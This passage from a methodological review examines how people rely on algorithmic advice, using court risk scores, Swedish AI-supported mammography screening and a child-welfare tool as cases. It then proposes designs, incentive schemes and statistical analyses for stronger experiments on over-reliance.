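Researchers can avoid many of these problems by studying decisions people make in their jobs. A judge or radiologist at work sees the usual mix of cases, and their mistakes have real consequences. But researchers then have less control over what happens, and often can't find out whether a decision was right.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether the person can leave jail before trial on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or must first pay cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that advises judges on this choice.

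The algorithm uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula combines these ratings with other information, such as the county's resources, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail.

The researchers randomized cases so that the judge saw the score and recommendation in about half of the hearings and decided the rest without them. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests. The researchers had already reported on the trial in 2020, so the hearings are several years old.

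This is a one-step design, so it can show the score's average effect but not which decisions it changed.

The analysis also treats the judge's decision as a forced choice. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, the judge could order monitoring, drug tests or no contact with certain people, but the researchers considered only whether the judge imposed cash bail.

### Scoring decisions when outcomes are missing

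Ben-Michael and colleagues count a false negative when someone given a signature bond commits a new offence, and a false positive when someone given cash bail would not have committed one on a signature bond.

Court records can show false negatives but not false positives, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and lenders face it with rejected applicants.

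Random assignment offers a partial solution. People who would not offend on a signature bond should make up about the same share of both groups, because chance decided which hearings had a score. Each of these people receives either a signature bond (a true negative, which researchers can count) or cash bail (a false positive, which they can't). If the score raises the number of true negatives, it must therefore lower the number of false positives by the same amount:

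change in false positives = −(change in true negatives)

The minus sign is missing from this equation in the published article, but the equation is correct in the preprint, and the theorem is correct in both versions. An invented example with 1,000 hearings in each group shows how the equation works.

| | Without score | With score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new offence | 600 | 610 | +10 |
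| Signature bond, new offence (false negative) | 150 | 130 | −20 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |
| Unnecessary cash bail (false positive) | Unknown | Unknown | −10 |

Mistakes fall by 30 per 1,000 hearings, even though nobody knows how many people received cash bail unnecessarily in either group.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This would be false if the judge told defendants their scores and this changed their behaviour. The method also does not account for whether cash bail prevents offending. If a defendant would offend on a signature bond, cash bail counts as the right decision even if the defendant pays it and offends anyway.

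### What the score changed

The preprint gives the number of decisions that matched the algorithm's recommendation, including the recommendations that the judge never saw.

| Recommendation | Judge agreed, score hidden | Judge agreed, score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Either | 659 of 943 (70%) | 716 of 948 (76%) |

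Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with the recommendations by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. The judge followed both kinds of recommendation more often, and the two changes nearly offset each other, so the share of people given cash bail barely differed without the score (25.2%) and with it (25.6%).

The score did not significantly change the share of false negatives, false positives or total mistakes, overall or for men, women, white people or non-white people. The researchers also found no clear evidence that the score helped the judge choose which recommendations to override.

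However, the analysis had little chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy. A rough calculation from the counts puts the margin of error for the change in total mistakes at about 7 percentage points either side. The score changed about 5.6% of the judge's decisions, assuming it only ever moved the judge towards its recommendation. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, the improvement would have been smaller than the margin of error. The evidence that the score slightly shifted the judge's decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it didn't improve their accuracy. The researchers describe the analysis as an illustration of their method because it uses only about 40% of the trial's cases.

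The trial may also understate the score's influence. The judge saw the score in half of the hearings and may have learned what kinds of people it rates as risky. If the judge used that knowledge in the other hearings, the two groups would look more alike. An earlier analysis found no sign of this, but Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that the test may have lacked statistical power.

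Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the court had always followed the algorithm. In 159 of the 1,891 cases, the algorithm recommended a signature bond but the judge imposed cash bail, so nobody knows whether the recommendation was right. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst possible results. Even at best, following the algorithm would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge deciding alone.

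According to the abstract, replacing the judge with the algorithm would make decisions less accurate, but this conclusion depends on how the two kinds of mistake are weighed. The judge was clearly better only if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who offends again. With equal weights, the comparison was inconclusive. The algorithm was never clearly better. Llama 3, an open language model now several generations old, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts.

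A judge who deferred to this algorithm more often would probably have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. In an experiment with more reliable advice, the same level of disagreement could look like under-reliance.

### A similar task online

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, gave a similar task to 1,156 people online. Each participant read short profiles of 40 defendants and estimated the probability that each would be arrested again or miss a court date. Participants answered in multiples of 10% from 0% to 100%, so they could express uncertainty, which a forced choice would have hidden.

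The researchers trained a real model on American court records from 1990 to 2009. They avoided the problem of missing outcomes by using only defendants whom courts had released. This let them score every estimate, but the sample left out people whom judges had kept in jail, perhaps because they seemed especially risky.

Participants earned a bonus based on a score for each estimate:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

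The outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. The last row of the table follows from the share of defendants in the sample who were arrested or missed court (32.3%) and is not from the study.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 |
| Model's estimate shown with the profile | 0.774 |
| Own estimate first, then the model's | 0.782 |
| Model's estimate shown, true outcome revealed afterwards | 0.751 |
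| Model alone | 0.803 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 |

The model's estimate made participants more accurate, and those who made their own estimate first did slightly better. But someone who knew the base rate and ignored the profiles could have done as well as the best group. Participants may have improved partly because the model gave them a better idea of how common arrests and missed court dates were, which an experienced judge probably already knows.

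Showing participants the outcomes removed the benefit of the model, although Berger and colleagues had found hints that feedback helps people work with AI. After the first case, many participants began to answer 0% or 100%, apparently because every outcome they saw was either yes or no. A defendant with a 30% risk either offends or doesn't, so one outcome is weak evidence of whether 30% was a good estimate.

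Green and Chen also found that participants did not rely on the model more when its estimates were better, and that they relied on it less with three of the five ways of showing the model. The researchers conclude that people are unlikely to recognise an algorithm's errors.

The quality measure weakens this conclusion. If a model's probabilities are accurate, its 10% estimates score 0.91 on average and its 50% estimates score 0.75. Participants who were more willing to accept a 50% estimate than a 10% one would therefore seem to prefer worse advice, even though both estimates were accurate.

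The experiment also found a racial difference that accuracy figures would not have shown. When the model's estimate was higher than participants' usual estimate, they gave it an average weight of 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. When participants made their own estimate first, this gap shrank from 0.38 to 0.07.

The table compares the online experiment with the court trial.

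| | Online experiment | Court trial |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 1,156 people recruited online | A judge |
| Information | Model's five inputs, race and gender | Everything available at the hearing |
| Answer | Probability of arrest or missing court | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Cases | Released defendants only | Released and detained people |
| Effect of the algorithm | More accurate in most conditions | No detectable change in accuracy |

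The judge had more information than the algorithm, whereas online participants had little beyond what the model used. The judge had to decide what to do about a risk as well as estimate it. A judge may accept that someone has a 40% risk of missing court and still consider cash bail unfair for a minor offence. An experiment that asks only for probabilities can't record that objection to bail.

Records from other courts also suggest that judges often resist these tools. Green and Chen cite studies from Kentucky and Virginia in which judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people and relied on the tools less over time. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the evidence on algorithms in criminal courts and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

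### AI in Swedish breast-cancer screening

Two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram in Sweden. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) compared this practice with screening supported by a commercial AI system. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one or the other and later excluded 19 from the analysis.

The AI system rated the risk of cancer in each mammogram, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine.

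*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening and the radiologists' workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results on interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one.

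| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The number of recalled women without cancer is the number of recalls minus the number of cancers found.)

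AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per woman screened than screening without AI, and it reduced the number of readings by 44%. With AI support, radiologists recalled 83 more women and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms.

The result for interval cancers is less certain. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported it under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 cases with AI and 93 without could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and it did show this.

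In cancer screening, sensitivity means the share of cancers found, which differs from its meaning in signal detection theory. The increase in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%.

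Outcomes are missing here too, because researchers can't observe what would have happened to the diagnosed women without a diagnosis. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number to begin with. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found later without AI, and others might never have caused harm, but researchers can't tell which. Encouragingly, 53 of the 76 additional cancers found at screening were invasive, meaning that they could spread.

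### What the screening trial says about reliance

In the mammography experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI was wrong. This is compatible with the good results in Sweden, since radiologists may overlook some cancers because the AI did not mark them but find a larger number because it marked them. The Swedish trial measured the net effect, so it can't show how often radiologists followed wrong advice.

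The trial also tested two changes together. In the AI group, the AI set the number of readings for each mammogram and marked the images. To separate the effects, researchers would have needed one group in which the AI only set the number of readings and another in which it only marked the images. A health service can use the combined result to decide whether to adopt both changes, but researchers can learn little from it about how advice changes a radiologist's judgment.

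The results come from four screening sites in southwest Sweden and one version of one product. The final results appeared in January 2026, more than three years after the last women joined the trial. Counting interval cancers requires long follow-up, but software can change several times in the meantime. Countries where only one radiologist normally reads each mammogram may also get different results, because they have no second reading for AI to replace.

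### Reading test images and patients' images

Cancer is rare in screening, and that low rate is hard to reproduce in an experiment. In the Swedish trial, doctors diagnosed about seven cancers per 1,000 women, counting both groups and interval cancers. A radiologist who read 50 typical mammograms would therefore have about a 30% chance of seeing even one cancer. Researchers usually add more cases of cancer to their test sets so that they can measure how many cancers radiologists find.

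The higher base rate of cancer in laboratory studies gives radiologists more reason to recall a woman with a doubtful image. They also know that no patient depends on the result, and may know that every image has a right answer. They may therefore perform differently than they would in a clinic.

*Radiologist Self-training* tested whether radiologists perform differently depending on where they read test sets. It compared 325 readings at workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces, by a total of 335 Australian radiologists, and found no significant overall difference in performance.

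This suggests that reading test images in a familiar clinic does not by itself make the results more realistic. But the radiologists were not randomly assigned to a place, and those at workshops had slightly more experience on average (12 years compared with 10.5). Everyone also read test images, so the study does not compare performance in the laboratory with performance in the care of real patients. To make that comparison, researchers would need to show radiologists the same images in both settings and ensure that they did not recognise the ones they had already read.

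### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Researchers can't ethically give wrong advice to people making decisions about children at risk, but software faults sometimes produce it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) used such a fault to study workers who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones need investigation. A real risk tool shows the workers a score for each call.

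For a time, a technical fault made the tool miscalculate some information about families' past contact with child-welfare services and display incorrect scores. Workers followed its recommendations less often when the score was incorrect. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that letting workers contradict the tool reduced the harm from the fault.

The likely reason is that the workers could look up the correct case history elsewhere in the computer system. By contrast, Sele and Chugunova's participants had only the same facts as the model, and Holbrook and colleagues' drone operators had only their memory. The child-welfare study suggests that people with a separate source of information can act as a check on an algorithm, even if they don't know that the software is faulty.

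The correct history would protect against some kinds of error better than others. It could reveal that a score was too high or too low for a particular family, but it would help less if the tool had used the right history and given it too much weight.

The study shows that workers relied less on miscalculated scores, which is good evidence that they used their own judgment. It does not show that their decisions were right, because a miscalculated score can still lead to the right decision, and a correct calculation does not guarantee one. To assess the decisions, researchers would need to know what happened to the children, including those whose cases nobody investigated.

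The fault was not a randomized experiment either, because it affected information about past contact with child-welfare services and so probably affected some kinds of family more than others. Workers might have disagreed with the tool more often about those families even if it had worked properly.

### Why approval rates don't measure over-reliance

Many organisations have records of how often people accept an algorithm's recommendations. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as editing files or sending messages, can also record how often users approve the actions an agent proposes. These records may cover far more decisions than any experiment, but a high approval rate is not evidence of over-reliance.

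People and algorithms often reach the same answer independently. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge's decisions matched 76% of the recommendations the judge saw and 70% of those the judge never saw.

An approval rate also depends on how good the proposals are:

approval rate = (share of good proposals × share of them approved) + (share of bad proposals × share of them approved)

Suppose that 95% of an agent's proposals are good. A user who approves all the good ones and rejects all the bad ones has an approval rate of 95%. A user who doesn't read the proposals and rejects one in 20 at random has the same rate but approves 95% of the bad ones. A user who approves everything has a rate of 100%, only five points higher than the first user's.

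To tell these users apart, researchers need to know which proposals were bad, and approval records don't usually show this. A proposal may look harmless but cause a problem weeks later. Nobody sees what a rejected proposal would have done, which is the selective labels problem again.

Approval may not be the user's final decision. A programmer might approve a change to a file, test it and then undo it. Counting that approval as over-reliance would be wrong, because the programmer still checked the work. A user who approves a payment, however, may not be able to reverse it.

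Users also choose whether to use an agent and sometimes which actions need their approval. Suppose half of an agent's users approve 95% of its proposals, the other half approve 75%, and all users receive the same number of proposals. The overall approval rate is 85%. If the more sceptical users stop using the agent, the rate rises to 95%, although nobody has become less careful. The rate can also fall as trust grows, if users let the agent carry out routine actions without asking and review only the risky ones.

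## What a stronger experiment would need

Workplace records rarely show which advice was wrong. In an experiment, researchers know this for every case because they choose the cases and often write the advice. A stronger experiment would keep that advantage and change the simplifications that most limit its conclusions. Each change needs a purpose, since a more realistic task isn't always more informative.

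### The Australian team's proposals

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest several changes to their shooting experiment. They would use labels that are right 80% of the time, with random errors, and show how confident the software is in each label. They would explain the stakes in more detail and limit the time for each decision. The scenarios would be longer and harder to see, with several people moving at once, and some figures would behave ambiguously or hide what they were doing.

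| Proposed change | What it would help to test | What could confuse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Labels right 80% of the time | Whether people use labels that are worth following | Each person sees fewer wrong labels |
| Confidence values | Whether people can tell which labels to doubt | The values also hint at the overall error rate |
| Time limit | Whether people rely on labels more when they have less evidence | Blurred footage also reduces the evidence |
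| Fuller briefing on the stakes | Whether people use the software to avoid blame | High stakes may slow people down while a deadline hurries them |
| Longer scenarios | Whether reliance changes as people tire | People also gain practice and get to know the labels |
| Ambiguous behaviour | Whether people follow labels when they are unsure | There may be no agreed right answer |

If the researchers made all these changes at once and trainees began to follow the labels, nobody could say which change was responsible.

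More accurate labels would also require more clips. Each trainee saw 12 clips, about eight of them labelled, and four of those labels were wrong. If labels were right 80% of the time, each trainee would see fewer than two wrong ones, and all 81 trainees together would see about 130 instead of 324. To see four wrong labels, each trainee would need 20 labelled clips.

Confidence values change what a person should do, even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose the software gives half its labels with 95% confidence and the rest with 65%, and these figures are accurate. It is then right 80% of the time overall. Someone who is right 70% of the time alone should follow the 95% labels, but generally keep their own answer when a 65% label contradicts it. Without the confidence values, the same person should follow every label.

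A stronger experiment would need to distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. In one, the evidence is unclear but there is a right answer, as when a figure reaches into a bag for 15 seconds before the clip shows what is inside. In the other, it is unclear whether shooting is justified even when all the facts are known. Researchers can measure over-reliance only in the first case, because measuring it requires a right answer.

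Researchers can cross two changes in one experiment, so that every combination occurs and they can estimate each effect separately. This would be faster than testing one change at a time.

### A worked design

In a hypothetical stronger experiment on bag screening, participants look at X-ray images and decide whether to clear each bag or stop it because they think it contains a weapon. A simulated aid advises some of them. The experiment tests short and long time limits, each with and without telling participants the aid's error rate. It also tests what happens when participants can look again or refer the bag to a supervisor.

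| Advice | Permitted responses | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clear or stop | 150 |
| Error rate undisclosed | Clear or stop | 150 |
| Error rate disclosed | Clear or stop | 150 |
| None | Clear, stop, second view or refer | 150 |
| Error rate disclosed | Clear, stop, second view or refer | 150 |

Each participant screens bags in two sessions on different days, 100 with a limit of 4 seconds per image and another 100 with a limit of 12 seconds. The researchers randomize which limit comes first. Separate sessions should reduce the problem Swaroop and colleagues had, where people kept hurrying after the timer was gone. If the order still affects the results, the researchers can compare only people's first sessions. A pilot should confirm that people without a deadline usually take between 4 and 12 seconds per image.

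Half of the bags contain a weapon, and everyone knows this. The aid is right about 80% of the bags with weapons and 80% of the harmless ones, so a person with advice gets 20 pieces of wrong advice under each time limit: 10 missed weapons and 10 false alarms. Weapons are much rarer in real screening, but if only 10% of the bags contained one, the aid would miss only two weapons per session. The balanced set allows a precise comparison of the time limits but can't show how often airport screeners would accept wrong advice.

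The researchers prepare five versions of the advice, so that each bag comes with wrong advice for a fifth of the advised participants and right advice for the rest. All 200 bags then contribute to the estimate of over-reliance, and they can compare participants' decisions on the same bag with right and wrong advice. The drawback is that this spreads errors evenly across the bags, whereas a real system would tend to fail on particular kinds of bag.

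People in the disclosed groups read that the aid is right about 80 of every 100 bags, whether or not they contain a weapon. People in the undisclosed group read only that it can make mistakes. Everyone first screens 40 training bags without advice and sees their own score under each limit. People in the disclosed groups therefore know both the aid's accuracy and their own, which they need to decide when to follow its advice.

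Participants get no feedback during the two main sessions, because feedback would gradually reveal the aid's error rate to the group that isn't told it. The results would therefore apply to work in which people seldom learn whether the advice was right. Participants who receive advice also estimate how often the aid is right, once before the first bag and again after the last. These estimates would help researchers judge whether following the aid was reasonable given what participants believed.

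The advice appears together with the image, because asking participants to answer first could reduce their reliance on it. The groups without advice show how often people would have been wrong anyway.

The participants are adults recruited online who pass a short test after training. Professional screeners would be better, but few airports could spare hundreds of them. Results from novices can also show whether a study of professionals is worth the expense.

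### Payments that reproduce the cost of errors

Online participants lose nothing if a weapon gets through, so researchers often use money to make mistakes matter. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed how 97 studies of decisions with AI paid online workers. Of these, 52 mentioned a bonus, usually without explaining the amount, and only 12 discussed how payment might have affected the results.

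They recommend that researchers first decide which behaviour the payment should encourage, then set a fair base rate, design any bonus, ask participants what they thought of the payment, and consider how it influenced the findings.

In the bag experiment, the payment should make people care about accuracy and give them a reason to refer doubtful cases. These points would do both:

| Response | Points |
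|---|---|
| Right answer | +10 |
| Wrong answer | −10 |
| Refer to a supervisor | +4 |
| Open a second view | −1 |

Someone who is right with probability p earns an average of 20p − 10 points by answering and 4 points by referring. These are equal when p is 0.7, so people should refer any bag on which they are less than 70% sure.

Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time alone disagrees with the aid, and the aid is right in 63% of such cases. If the person must clear or stop the bag, the best choice is to follow the aid, which earns 2.6 points on average. If the person can also refer the bag, referring it is better. Both people have the same information, but only the person without the referral option will sometimes follow wrong advice. If adding that option removes most of the over-reliance, much of it came from the forced choice.

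The number of points deducted for the second view also matters. If the second view is as informative as the first and shares none of its errors, taking it for 1 point is about as good as referring the bag. With a larger deduction, the second view would almost never be worth taking, and with a smaller one, there would often be no reason to refer. The pilot should check that participants use both options.

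At half a cent per point, someone who is right on 75% of the bags earns a $5 bonus for the two sessions. Nobody can lose base pay. Kaur and colleagues warn that large penalties may discourage people from taking part, and deductions from base pay would also be unfair to people who tried hard and did badly.

The researchers could penalize a missed weapon more heavily than a false alarm, since missing a weapon is the worse error at an airport. If people lost 30 points for a miss and had to either clear or stop each bag, they should stop any bag with more than a one-in-three chance of containing a weapon. Many false alarms would then be worth accepting, so the researchers would have to change their definition of a mistake.

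Kaur and colleagues also discuss paying more for right answers when the AI is wrong. This would discourage blind agreement, but they note that it also encourages the behaviour researchers want to measure. Such a scheme could give participants good reason to ignore a useful aid. Suppose a right answer earned five times as much when the advice was wrong, and nothing was deducted for mistakes. With an aid that is right 80% of the time, always following the advice would earn 0.8 units per case, and always rejecting it would earn 1.0.

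Financial stakes can't fully substitute for the risk of harm. One study that varied payment found that rewards affected over-reliance. Another found that the amount at stake did not affect trust, at least within the small range it tested.

### The hypothesis and the analysis

The main hypothesis is that wrong advice causes more errors when people have less time. It concerns the three groups that can only clear or stop a bag.

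To test this, an experiment needs a group without advice as well as a count of how often people follow wrong advice, because hurried people make more errors even without advice. The invented results below show how that group helps.

| | 4 seconds | 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with wrong advice | 60% | 40% |
| Wrong answers on the same bags without advice | 35% | 25% |
| Errors caused by the advice | 25 points | 15 points |

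Participants follow 20 points more of the wrong advice with the shorter limit, but 10 of those points are errors that people make without any advice. The quantity to estimate is the other 10 points:

extra harm from hurry = (errors caused by wrong advice at 4 seconds) − (errors caused by wrong advice at 12 seconds)

A positive result would not prove that hurried people are biased, because a rational person with less evidence also gives advice more weight. To claim bias, the researchers would have to show that people in the disclosed group scored worse than they could have with the evidence they had, which requires a separate analysis of the participants' own accuracy and confidence.

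The analysis has to allow for differences between people and between bags. A multilevel logistic regression does this:

log odds of a wrong answer = average + effect of short limit + effect of wrong advice + effect of both together + differences between people + differences between bags

In this model, each person has their own error rate and response to the deadline. Each bag has its own difficulty, and the deadline and the wrong advice can matter more for some bags than for others. Leaving out these differences would make the result look more certain than it is.

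The researchers should convert the model's results from log-odds back into percentages before testing the hypothesis. Suppose that hurry raises errors from 10% to 20% without advice and from 40% to 60% with wrong advice. Wrong advice then adds 10 percentage points to the harm from hurry, but on the log-odds scale the two increases are equal, so the interaction is zero. A researcher who chose the scale after seeing the data could report either a clear interaction or none.

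A secondary question is whether disclosing the error rate changes how much more often people follow wrong advice when they are in a hurry. Another is whether people wrongly clear or stop fewer bags when they can look again or refer. Comparing people who have these options with and without advice shows whether advice makes them less willing to refer. The experiment should also measure how often people reject right advice, because a change that makes them suspicious of all advice will reduce over-reliance too.

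### Setting the sample size by simulation

The simple power formula doesn't fit this experiment well, because the same people work under both limits and the same bags appear in every group. Researchers can find the sample size by simulating the experiment on a computer:

1. They create imaginary participants and bags, using a pilot to estimate how much each varies.
2. They assume a size for the effect and generate an answer for every bag that each participant sees.
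3. They run the planned analysis on the imaginary data and record whether it detects the effect.
4. They repeat this 1,000 times. The share of runs that detect the effect is the statistical power.
5. They try other group sizes, more variation between people and a realistic number of dropouts.

Researchers should also run the simulation with no true effect, to check that the analysis doesn't find one too often. When the simulation includes an effect, its size should be the smallest that would matter in practice rather than an estimate from a small pilot, because such estimates are often exaggerated.

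*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering, proposes requiring a p-value below 0.005 for new claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping the same statistical power at this threshold takes about 70% more participants.

It also advises that testing an interaction, such as whether disclosure changes the effect of a deadline, takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect of the same size, when each condition has a separate group of people. If the interaction is half as large as the main effect, testing it takes 16 times as many people as testing the main effect.

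The bag experiment needs fewer people because everyone works under both limits. If the effect of the deadline varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, both between people and between bags, then by a rough calculation 150 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting 8 points of extra harm at the stricter threshold. The experiment would have a similar chance of detecting that disclosure halves a 20-point rise in the share of wrong advice people follow. Researchers should replace these figures with results from the simulation before recruiting participants.

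The researchers also have to decide in advance what result would count against the hypothesis. Suppose they agree that less than 6 points of extra harm would be too small to matter. If the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 6, the result counts against the hypothesis. If the true effect is zero, the experiment has about an 80% chance of producing such a result. If the interval runs from −1 to 9, the researchers should report that the experiment was inconclusive.

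Researchers would also need evidence that the time limit put participants under enough pressure before they could interpret a negative result. If people without advice were as accurate in 4 seconds as in 12, the pressure was too weak to test the hypothesis.

### How reliance changes with repeated use

Two sessions show little about how people treat an aid after months of use. Wang and Baiocchi searched for randomised trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026, using an AI research tool for most of the screening. Only 51 of the 274 trials they included measured whether the effect changed with repeated use, although every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once.

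A hypothetical experiment could separate four effects by comparing four groups of screeners who work on the same day and differ only in their earlier experience with an aid.

| Experience with the aid | Accuracy that day |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Has it for the first time | 78% |
| Has had it every day | 74% |
| Had it every day until now, when it was removed | 66% |

The immediate effect is the gain on first use, here 8 points. The habituation effect is the change that comes with repeated use, here a loss of 4 points. Their sum is the global effect, 4 points, which is all an ordinary trial measures. The skilling effect compares people who no longer have the aid with people who never had it. Here it is −4 points, which suggests that the screeners have lost some of their skill.

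An organisation would respond differently to each pattern. If an aid does harm at first but helps later, staff may need practice before they use it on real cases. If it helps less over time, they may have stopped checking its advice or started ignoring it. The four effects don't show which of these happened, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest follow-up interviews.

Many trials, including the Wisconsin court trial, decide at random for each case whether to show the advice. This can give the wrong answer if earlier advice affects later decisions. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and makes people 10 points more likely to agree with it at first, then a further 20 points more likely after long use. Each extra agreement corrects an error four times out of five and causes one otherwise, so constant use raises accuracy by 18 points. If the trial hides the advice in a random half of cases, people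 get only half the exposure, and the measured gain is 12 points in the simplest version of Wang and Baiocchi's model.

One proposal is a stepped double wedge design. Some people always have the algorithmic aid and some never do. Others start without it and receive it at different times, or start with it and lose it at different times. At each point, researchers can compare new users, experienced users, former users and people who have never used it.

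The design needs many people because it divides them among many schedules. In one set of simulations, it needed at least 175 people to estimate the global effect more accurately than randomising each case did when habituation was strong, and more than 3,600 when it was weak. The median trial in the review had 89 people. For small samples, Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving half of the people the aid throughout and the other half no aid, which measures the global effect but not the other three effects.

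A third session would add a simple version of this design to the bag experiment. Half of the people who had worked with the aid would lose it, and half of those who had worked without it would receive it. Researchers could then estimate all four effects, though only after two days of use.

### Rules for a trial of an AI system

The bag experiment uses scripted advice, so the aid stays the same throughout. A working AI system may change during a trial, and if the supplier updates the model halfway through, early and late participants receive different treatments. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends fixing the model version and recording its settings.

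Participants can also change the treatment. People assigned to work without AI may open a chatbot in another window, which makes the two groups more alike and hides part of the effect. The recommendations include monitoring which tools people use and giving both groups the same screen, with the AI features disabled for one group. In the bag experiment, people without advice would see an empty panel where the advice would be, so that an effect of the layout isn't mistaken for an effect of the advice.

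Before collecting data, researchers should publish their plan, name one main outcome and set rules for excluding participants. They should then report the results with and without the excluded participants. In the bag experiment, these rules should use only the training bags, which come without advice. This avoids the problem in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the rule for spotting inattentive students may have removed those who relied most on the aid.

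The recommendations include stating exactly which people and conditions a result covers. For the bag experiment, a suitable claim would be that, over two sessions with trained novices using an aid with 80% reliability, every 100 pieces of wrong advice caused 10 more errors at 4 seconds than at 12. The claim that time pressure makes people overtrust AI would go far beyond the evidence.

According to the document, nobody has yet tested whether following these recommendations produces better research. The recommendations are also demanding. A team with 30 pathologists can't meet the stricter threshold for a modest effect, but it can still publish its plan, report its uncertainty and share its data for others to pool.

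### From a cheap test to a field trial

No single experiment can offer tight control, professional participants and real consequences all at once. Researchers can instead run a sequence of studies and decide after each one whether the next is worth doing.

| Step | Reason to continue | Reason to stop or redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with about 30 novices | The shorter limit lowers accuracy without advice | The limit makes no difference |
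| Forced-choice test, with and without extra options | The extra harm is large enough to matter, or a remedy looks promising | The confidence interval rules out an important effect |
| Simulation with professional screeners | The problem persists, or the remedy works, when people can use their usual checks | Professionals catch the errors, or the remedy causes long delays |
| Silent run at work | The system's errors resemble those in the simulation | It errs more often or on different cases |
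| Field trial | The benefits outweigh the harms that the trial measures | Errors or delays reach a limit set in advance |

The forced-choice test would be cheap, at about $17,000 before platform fees. That would pay 750 participants $12 an hour for about an hour and a half each, plus an average bonus of $5.

A negative result at this step is a reason to stop studying the effect in this form, but it doesn't show that a system is safe, because the participants were novices who used the aid for only two sessions.

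The simulation would cost more per person and could test fewer questions. Screeners would work through a queue of bags with a real system, and they could open a bag or call a colleague. Suppose 40 screeners each work one four-hour shift with the system's error rate disclosed and one without, and see 800 bags per shift. If 2% of the bags contain a weapon and the system misses a tenth of them, each screener would encounter one or two missed weapons per shift, or about 64 across all 40 screeners in each condition. With that many, the experiment could detect a difference in the share of missed weapons that screeners catch only if it were roughly 25 percentage points or more.

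The simulation therefore can't repeat the precise comparison from the first test. It can show whether screeners use the extra checks when other passengers are waiting, a pressure that a timer doesn't reproduce. It can also reveal practical problems, such as a warning that everyone closes without reading.

In a silent run, the system processes real bags and stores its recommendations, but nobody at the checkpoint sees them. This doesn't affect passengers, and it shows how often staff already agree with the system. If the airport opens a random sample of bags, it can also estimate how common weapons are and the system's error rate on its own passengers' bags. It could then tell staff that error rate.

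The field trial should randomly assign the system to whole checkpoints rather than to individual screeners. Otherwise, a screener without the system may adopt the opinions of a colleague who has it. With only a few checkpoints, however, the comparison has little statistical power, even if hundreds of people work there.

Researchers can't ethically give screeners deliberately wrong advice about real bags, but they could add test images of bags with weapons to the normal stream and let the system make its own mistakes on them. If a screener follows wrong advice about a test image, no weapon reaches an aircraft, and the screen can immediately show that the image was a test. Staff should know that the trial includes test images, and managers should not use the results to discipline individuals.

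The steps above also raise ethical questions. Before the experiment starts, researchers should tell people in the undisclosed group that some information is being withheld, and they should provide it afterwards. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues would like to study guilt and shame after fatal mistakes in their simulations. Participants would need to be able to leave without penalty and get support afterwards, especially trainees whose superiors helped to recruit them.

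The sequence could take several years, and the system may change several times during it. Researchers can reduce this problem by first studying how people respond to advice that is 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% reliable. Those results don't depend on a particular product, so they can still be useful when a better one is released.

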